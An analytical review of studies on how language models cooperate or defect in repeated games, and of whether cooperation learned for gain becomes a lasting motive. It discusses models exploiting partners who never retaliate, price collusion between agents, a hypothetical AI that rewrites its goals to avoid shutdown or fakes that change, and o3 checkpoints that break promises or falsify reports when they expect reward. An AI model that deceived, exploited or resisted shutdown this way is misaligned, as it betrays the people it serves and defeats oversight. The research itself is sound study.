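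Average cooperation hardly changed between Claude 3.5, which cooperated in 56.8 per cent of rounds, and the newer Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which cooperated in 56.7. But as a group, the newer models cooperated in 91.2 per cent of rounds with generous partners, compared with 74.4 for the older models, and in only 17.7 per cent with extortionate partners. This is close to what the optimistic view predicts, because the newer models cooperated when their partners reliably rewarded it.

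Some of the older models' defections seem to have come from misunderstanding the game. De Melo and colleagues also tested a "harmony game", in which cooperating is best for a player whatever its partner does. The older models cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, while the newer ones always did. However, the generations differ in much more than reasoning, including size and training data. In the main runs, the experimenters asked only the newer models to explain each choice, which could also have changed their behavior.

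The newer models mostly refused to give in to the extortioners, although giving in would have earned them more. They might have refused in case the partner relented. They also cooperated in 61.9 per cent of rounds with partners who had a good reputation and 41.5 per cent with those who had a bad one. The experimenters had assigned the reputations independently of how the partners played, so even a generous partner lost cooperation if it was given a bad reputation.

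People seem willing to cooperate with recent models too. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 126 people play prisoner's dilemmas of uncertain length against GPT-5.2, with chances to chat. Cooperation was high, and at first it was similar to the level an earlier experiment had found between people.

The average rate of cooperation can be misleading. *Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025) found that two older models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, cooperated more than people typically do and rarely retaliated against partners who defected less than 30 per cent of the time. A more capable partner could have exploited them. If later models cooperate less, it may only be because they are better at protecting themselves.

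### Last rounds and easy victims

A model's behavior when cooperation no longer benefits it can help reveal why it was cooperating. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9 per cent of the time in the first round and more than 54 per cent through the ninth. It never cooperated in the tenth. This is roughly how Kreps and colleagues expected a self-interested player to behave if its partner wasn't sure what kind of player it was. Gemini's written reasoning also changed, from talk of trust and reputation in the earlier rounds to strategy and defection in the last.

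Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in the last round, averaged over partners that included some that always defected. Affonso suggests the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may simply not have applied backward induction. In de Melo and colleagues' games, GPT-5.2 always defected against generous partners in the last round, while Claude 4.6 always cooperated with them. The two models had treated generous partners similarly until then, so someone who watched only the earlier rounds could easily have missed the difference.

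A self-interested player has reason to defect much sooner if its partner never retaliates. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes 30-round games in which a model with publicly available weights was told only that there was a good chance of another round. For each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers estimated the probability it assigned to its partner always cooperating and the probability that it would defect. In round 14 of one game, the estimated probability of defection rose sharply once the model had assigned a high probability to its partner always cooperating.

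GPT-4 did something similar in an earlier experiment. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds after being told that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate.

A player loses nothing later by defecting against a partner who doesn't retaliate, so neither model was being short-sighted. Greater capability can therefore lead to more cooperation with partners who retaliate and less with those who don't. People who kept giving an AI whatever it needed, however it treated them, would be among the partners who don't retaliate.

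### Competing for profit

Few of these experiments closely resemble business. An exception is *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), in which agents based on Google's Gemini Pro competed in two simple markets. In one, each agent chose a quantity, and its profit was that quantity multiplied by (15 minus the total quantity chosen by all agents).

If both agents chose a quantity of 5, each would earn 25, and neither could earn more by changing its quantity alone. If both chose 3.75, each would earn about 28.1. In one run, both agents started at 5. One cut its quantity to 4 in the second round, the other followed in the third, and both had reached 3.75 by the fifth.

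They also responded to cheating. When the experimenters raised one agent's quantity to 5.625, the other retaliated by raising its own to 5. When the experimenters cut the first agent's quantity to 2.5, the other returned to 3.75. Cooperation broke down as the last round approached. One agent raised its quantity to 4.5 in the ninth round, and in the tenth an agent chose 5.25, its most profitable quantity in a final round.

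The length of the relationship mattered here, as the optimistic view predicts. When the instructions told agents to consider only the current round, they settled on the selfish equilibrium. But cooperation broke down when one agent had much more to gain from the market than the other, and both abruptly started choosing whatever was most profitable for themselves. Cooperation also failed in groups of more than two when agents could see only the total quantity and not what each agent had chosen.

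The agents also had help from their instructions in the other market, where they bid for shares of a resource. Yao and colleagues told them that everyone would gain if all the bids were lower, and told them to match low bids and punish exploitation. With plainer instructions to earn as much as possible over several rounds, the agents changed their behavior only slowly. Yao and colleagues mostly describe individual runs, so it is unclear how often other agents would behave the same way.

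If the two agents in the first market were sellers, and the price was 15 minus their total output, cooperating would raise the price from 5 to 7.5. Each agent would earn 12.5 per cent more, and their customers would pay 50 per cent more per unit.

### Familiar games, wording and small stakes

Language models are trained on much writing about the prisoner's dilemma, so they may be repeating it instead of working out the consequences of their moves. Experimenters try to prevent this by renaming the moves. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), for example, players choose between green and brown.

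Giving the choices in a game new names may not stop models from recognising it. De Melo and colleagues presented their game as a choice between a green project and a blue one, but Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 both explained some of their moves as tit-for-tat. Recognising the game is not a problem in itself, since people who have studied game theory can use it too. But a model might play well in a game it has read about and still miss a similar opportunity to cooperate in a long negotiation, where nobody has labelled the moves or listed the payoffs.

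Small changes in wording can also change the results. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 never cooperated again after a partner defected once, even when the partner cooperated in every later round. When told that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it was cooperating again by the third round, which could be a sensible response to new information. The difference between two results for Gemini models is harder to explain. Gemini 3 always cooperated with generous partners of good reputation in the last round of de Melo and colleagues' games, while Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the last round of Affonso's. The partners, payoffs and instructions all differed, so either result alone is a poor basis for predicting how these models treat a partner they no longer need.

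*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that researchers should check for such effects before they draw conclusions. It keeps the game fixed and varies how the instructions describe the player's character, the rules and the history of play, with 30 simulations of each version. Technical choices can also affect the results. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), the software records a defection if it can't read a model's answer after one retry, so a formatting error would be counted as a betrayal.

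*The Memory Curse* (2026) argues that longer memory can make models less cooperative with each other, although in one of its examples Llama 4 Scout still reasons cooperatively when shown the last 80 rounds. If longer memory often had this effect, better records of agents' past behavior could deter cheating but also make some agents less willing to cooperate.

These games differ most from the situations that worry pessimists in their stakes. The models play for points, which they can't use to pursue a goal outside the game. Offering more points doesn't change that, although *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* reports that the size of the payoffs affects how models play. Li and Shirado also found that o1 cooperated somewhat more when it had more to contribute.

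Students at Warwick played for real money, but they could gain very little by cheating. Cheating put 23 units at risk in each later round, which adds up to an expected 69 units given a 75 per cent chance of another round each time. If cheating had gained more than that, a purely self-interested student would have done better by cheating even a partner who was sure to retaliate, and high scorers might have noticed this first.

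The players also could not stop their partners from retaliating. In Saklakov's model, an agent that can prevent retaliation has more reason to take control the more it values the future. To test this, a game would have to let a player gain that ability, and the player would have to believe it was real.

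## Whether cooperation adopted for gain becomes a lasting motive

A shopkeeper who starts being polite for the money may end up being polite to people who will never buy anything. If something similar happened to an agent that first cooperated only for gain, its partners would have less to fear once they could no longer retaliate or notice cheating. The agent might choose to become trustworthy because it expected to benefit, or experience might make it trustworthy without any such choice.

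### Choosing to be trustworthy

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that self-interested people have a reason to change how they make decisions. A "straightforward maximiser" breaks an agreement whenever it would gain by doing so. A "constrained maximiser" keeps agreements with those it expects to do the same, even when it could gain by cheating, and defects against everyone else.

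Constrained maximisers would do better than cheats if everyone could see everyone else's character, because nobody would cooperate with the cheats, but they would do worse if character were hidden. Gauthier thought people were "translucent", meaning that others can judge their character better than chance but sometimes get it wrong.

Gauthier worked out how accurate these judgments have to be. In one example, a player gets 1 for cheating a cooperator, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection and 0 for being cheated. A share *r* of the population are trustworthy agents (constrained maximisers), and the rest are cheats. Two trustworthy agents who meet recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*. A trustworthy agent who meets a cheat is fooled with probability *q*. In all other cases both sides defect.

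Everyone starts from the 1/3 for mutual defection. A trustworthy agent gains 1/3 when it finds a partner and loses 1/3 when a cheat fools it, so on average it gets

1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3.

A cheat gains 2/3 whenever it fools someone trustworthy, and so gets

1/3 + 2*rq*/3.

Being trustworthy is better when *rp* > (1 − *r*)*q* + 2*rq*, which simplifies to

*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

When half the population is trustworthy, trustworthy agents do better than cheats only if they recognise each other (with probability *p*) more than three times as often as cheats fool them (with probability *q*). If *p* is 90 per cent and *q* is 20 per cent, trustworthy agents have an average payoff of 0.45 and cheats 0.40. If *q* rises to 40 per cent, trustworthy agents average about 0.42 and cheats 0.47.

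| Share of the population that is trustworthy | Recognition must exceed errors by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 90% | 2.1 |

Trustworthiness is hardest to justify where it is rare. If trustworthy agents recognise each other four times as often as they are fooled, being trustworthy is the better choice only when more than a third of the population is already trustworthy. Even in a population with almost no cheats, they must recognise each other more than twice as often as they are fooled.

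Human judgment may not be that good, at least among strangers. In *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan let people talk in small groups for half an hour before playing a single-round prisoner's dilemma. About 74 per cent cooperated. Of those whom a partner expected to cooperate, 81 per cent did, and of those expected to defect, 57 per cent defected. These figures imply that partners took about 89 per cent of cooperators for cooperators, but also about 60 per cent of defectors. A cooperator was therefore at most 1.5 times as likely as a defector to be taken for a cooperator, which is too low a ratio for Gauthier's example whatever the mix of cooperators and defectors in the population. People presumably judge their friends and colleagues much better than this.

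One objection is that seeming trustworthy would work as well as being trustworthy. A perfect fake would fool others as often as trustworthy agents recognised each other, so *p*/*q* would be 1 and honesty would never be the better choice. Gauthier replied that trustworthy people have a strong reason to get better at spotting fakes. But fakes also have a reason to get better at deceiving them, and the argument doesn't show which side would win. For an AI, the answer may also depend on who is judging it, since another AI that could read its code would be harder to fool than people who could only talk to it.

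In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a man who takes a drug that makes him irrational so that a robber's threats won't work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence isn't. In the same way, someone might benefit from having an honest character and yet have no reason to keep a particular promise. Gauthier thought that if it is rational to have the character, it is rational to act on it. For predicting how an agent will behave, it matters less which of them is right than whether the agent can make a lasting change to its character.

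Even if the change lasted, it would protect only some people. Peter Danielson argued in *Artificial Morality* (1992) that a player can do better than Gauthier's constrained maximiser by also exploiting anyone who would cooperate unconditionally, as PrudentBot does. And a constrained maximiser keeps an agreement only if it expects to do better than it would if nobody cooperated. Gauthier accepted that this kind of morality leaves out those who have nothing to contribute. An AI with this character might consider itself free to break its word once people were no longer useful partners.

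### An AI that changes its own goals

An AI might be able to rewrite its goals, whereas people can't simply decide to have a different character. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an AI would sometimes want to do this. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If intelligent agents change their goals to get along with others, their goals will depend partly on how intelligent they are.

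Normally an agent has a strong reason to keep its goals. A paperclip maximiser that considers switching to thumbtacks will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which will almost always be the one it has. Miller and colleagues describe an exception, in which a paperclip maximiser reaches human-level intelligence and realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but they would know that it would break the promise as soon as it was safe to do so. So it changes its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, because it expects to make more paperclips that way.

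Suppose an AI would make 1,000 paperclips if it kept running, but there is a 90 per cent chance that its programmers will turn it off if it keeps its current goals. It can then expect to make 100. If it adopts new goals that halve its output, and the programmers leave it running as a result, it can expect to make 500.

In the story, the AI then extends its concern to all of humanity, because anyone it left out would have good reason to fear it. It also rewrites its code to make its goals easier for people to read. It no longer wants to overpower humanity by the time it is able to.

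This would solve the problem that defeats most promises from a party that is growing stronger, because the AI would no longer need to fear anyone to go on treating people well. It would judge any further change by its new goals, so it would have the same reason to protect them that it once had to protect the old ones.

Miller and colleagues set three conditions for an AI to change its own goals in this way. It must expect to do better by its old goals, it must care how others will treat it, and others must be able to see its goals at least partly. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent around would fail the second condition and leave its goals alone. The third matters just as much, because an AI that can hide its goals may do better by faking the change. If the paperclip maximiser had a 60 per cent chance of fooling its programmers, it could expect 600 paperclips from faking, compared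 with 500 from changing. It changes because it isn't yet clever enough to fool everyone and then strike, which Miller and colleagues acknowledge would have been its first choice.

People also wouldn't know for certain that a visible change was permanent. The AI in the story worries that its earlier self may have hidden a mechanism to restore the old goals and then altered its memories to cover this up. It uses a lot of computing power to search for such a mechanism. If the AI can't be sure, people inspecting it from outside would presumably be even less sure. An AI's ability to rewrite its goals also makes its good reputation less reassuring, as retraining by a developer does.

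An AI that changes its own motives to become a better bargaining partner doesn't always become kinder, either. It often can't make a believable threat, because carrying out the threat after the victim has refused would only waste resources. It could solve this by giving itself a real desire for revenge. The technique that makes its promises credible would then make its extortion credible too, although Miller and colleagues also describe an AI that makes itself hate giving in to blackmail.

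They expect the pressure to change to be greatest when many AIs of similar strength are struggling to survive. Each would keep giving up a little more of its original goal in exchange for better treatment by the others, until nearly all of them had almost the same goals. But these would be the goals that appealed most to other AIs, and people with little power over an AI's survival would have little influence on the goals it ended up with.

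### Learned norms and the wish for approval

Most people who keep promises never decided to become that sort of person. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett and Byrnes disagree about how people become that way. Barnett thinks social behavior is mostly learned, and expects AIs to become attached to useful rules much as people did. On this view, evolution gave people mostly basic, physical preferences, such as preferring a room at 20 degrees Celsius to one at 10.

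Byrnes thinks the attachment comes from an innate drive that makes most people care a great deal about doing what would look good to those they respect. To them it feels like doing the right thing, and they would be offended if someone called it seeking approval. Byrnes would not use the word "norm" at all for AIs without this drive.

Barnett could be right about where the rules come from, and Byrnes about why people stay attached to them. What people approve of is clearly learned to a large extent, since it differs between cultures and changes faster than evolution could explain. For most of history, few people questioned slavery, which nearly everyone now finds abhorrent. A drive to win approval would still attach people to whatever rules their society taught.

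For AI, the second question matters more, and sociopaths are some evidence for Byrnes's answer. They grow up under the same laws as everyone else and have the same reasons to coordinate, but they don't come to care about the rules the way other people do. So having those reasons isn't always enough to produce the motive. This doesn't prove that sociopaths lack the motive because they lack the wish for approval. It also doesn't show that an AI could get the motive only the way people do, since developers can choose what an AI learns from and what they reward.

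### Habits from repeated games

Experiments can test whether cooperation learned for gain carries over to situations with nothing to gain. In *Habits of Virtue* (2016), Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. For some, each game had a 7 in 8 chance of continuing after every round, which made cooperation worthwhile, while for others the chance was 1 in 8, which made defection the better choice. Everyone then played single-round games in which nobody could reward or punish them later.

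People who had come from the long games were more generous and trusting in the single-round ones, and more willing to punish selfishness at their own expense. Habits learned for gain therefore persisted after the gain was gone, but the experiment covered only one session, so it can't show whether they would survive a week of being cheated. The short games presumably taught less friendly habits.

The effect was strongest among people who relied on intuition, measured by their answers to questions with a tempting wrong answer. People who stopped to think seem to have noticed that the situation had changed.

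There is reason to doubt that the habits of very capable agents would last, because a habit is useful when thinking takes a lot of effort. Suppose someone could safely gain 20 by cheating in one of every hundred dealings, and that checking each dealing for such a chance takes effort worth 1. Checking brings in only 0.2 on average, so they do better to be honest out of habit. If checking took an AI effort worth only 0.01, it would do better to check every time. GPT-4o cooperated much less in single rounds when Li and Shirado made it reason at length, so its cooperation without that reasoning may have been a fragile habit of this kind.

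On the other hand, an agent that has come to *value* cooperation would have no reason to give it up after thinking it over. The people who played the long games may also have come to value it somewhat. We can't tell from generosity in a single round whether someone is acting from an unexamined habit or from a motive that would survive examination.

### Models that follow the grader

Developers train modern AI models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually an automated program, scores what the model does. A model that scores well by cooperating might come to value cooperation, or it might learn to do whatever the grader rewards. A model of either kind would behave the same way as long as the grader rewards cooperation.

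In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a way to test whether a model follows its grader, which they call reward-seeking. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. The other learned the reverse. If the model is reward-seeking, the two copies will behave differently, each favoring what it learned the grader rewards.

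They tested the method on three models they had trained to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most cases, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader.

They then applied it to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Some of the documents concerned trivial points of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Models from later stages sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. The models changed comparatively little over the run when the conflict was between two of the others, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

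Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The left-hand column suggests that the late model kept its promises mainly when it expected a reward, although the right-hand column alone would suggest that training had made it more trustworthy. In one case the model wrote that it would make the promise and then break it, and called this "explicit deception". Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

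The late model resembles a player who cooperates with partners who retaliate and exploits those who don't. This is evidence against the hope that a model which behaves well for reward will automatically come to value it. OpenAI designed this run to improve capabilities, so it isn't evidence about a model trained to cooperate. The method also doesn't show whether a model pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals.

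On two of the four main coding tests, the evidence that models from later training stages followed the grader more was mixed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this type of training, and found no such effect. So reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model follow its grader, and nobody yet knows how often it does.

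### Which traits spread in training

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues offer a way to measure what makes a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Their mathematical framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many tasks, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* proposes a similar hypothesis based on a toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is varied enough.

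Suppose, as a simplification, that each training task doubles how often a model uses any approach that scored well in it. After ten tasks, an approach that scored well in only one is twice as common as before, while one that scored well in all ten is 1,024 times as common. The broader approach could therefore start at 1 in 10,000, reach about 1 in 10, and overtake a narrower one that went from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50.

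A real disposition to cooperate could spread in the same way if cooperation scored well in every task. But graders sometimes reward cheating by mistake. Suppose a disposition doubles each time it is rewarded, and graders reward cheating in 10 tasks out of 100. Reward-seeking then doubles 100 times and honest cooperation only 90 times, so reward-seeking grows by a factor 1,024 times as large. Varied training may therefore help cooperation last, but only if graders very rarely reward anything else.

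Højmark and colleagues have some direct evidence that rewarding cheating can make a model's behavior depend more on its beliefs about the grader. They tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on its coding tests. On one point of coding style, those beliefs changed its behavior by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the difference rose only from 2 points to 15.

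### Whether good behavior generalises

Developers can also reward good behavior directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI with realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits. The trained models improved on dozens of tests of aligned and beneficial behavior, including in areas the training had not covered, and the improvement persisted under adversarial pressure.

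Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated OpenAI's experiment with open models, rewarding traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. They used their own training data because OpenAI had not released the details of its data. GPT-OSS-20B showed the same main results and was also more resistant to prompts that pushed it to adopt a bad persona. Results with other models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data wasn't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

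The model's improvement in unfamiliar areas is encouraging for anyone who hopes that training can produce lasting motives, because a model that had only memorised the right responses would not have improved there. But a model that was good at guessing what a grader rewards might have, since tests of good behavior also have graders and a capable model can often work out what they are looking for. Combining the two methods would give a better answer. Researchers could train a model to cooperate, convince one copy that graders now reward exploitation, and see whether that copy kept cooperating.

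Comparisons between companies also suggest that training shapes how cooperative a model is. Affonso found that a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size, generation or ability to reason. When dividing a sum with someone who could reject the offer, Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 per cent, while people offer about 40 per cent on average. OpenAI's newest models offered less. If foresight alone determined how models treat others, equally capable models from different companies should play more alike. But training can also make models less cooperative. According to *Coopshift* (2026), the training that follows a model's initial learning from text amplifies the "memory curse", in which giving models longer memory reduces their cooperation.

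Cooperation can spread between models without changing what any of them values. In *You Only Align Once* (2026), researchers trained one model to cooperate and placed it in a group of unmodified ones. This raised cooperation among agents based on Llama 3.1 8B from 65 to 92 per cent. The other agents had received no new training, so they were responding to the group they were in and might well stop cooperating if the trained model left.
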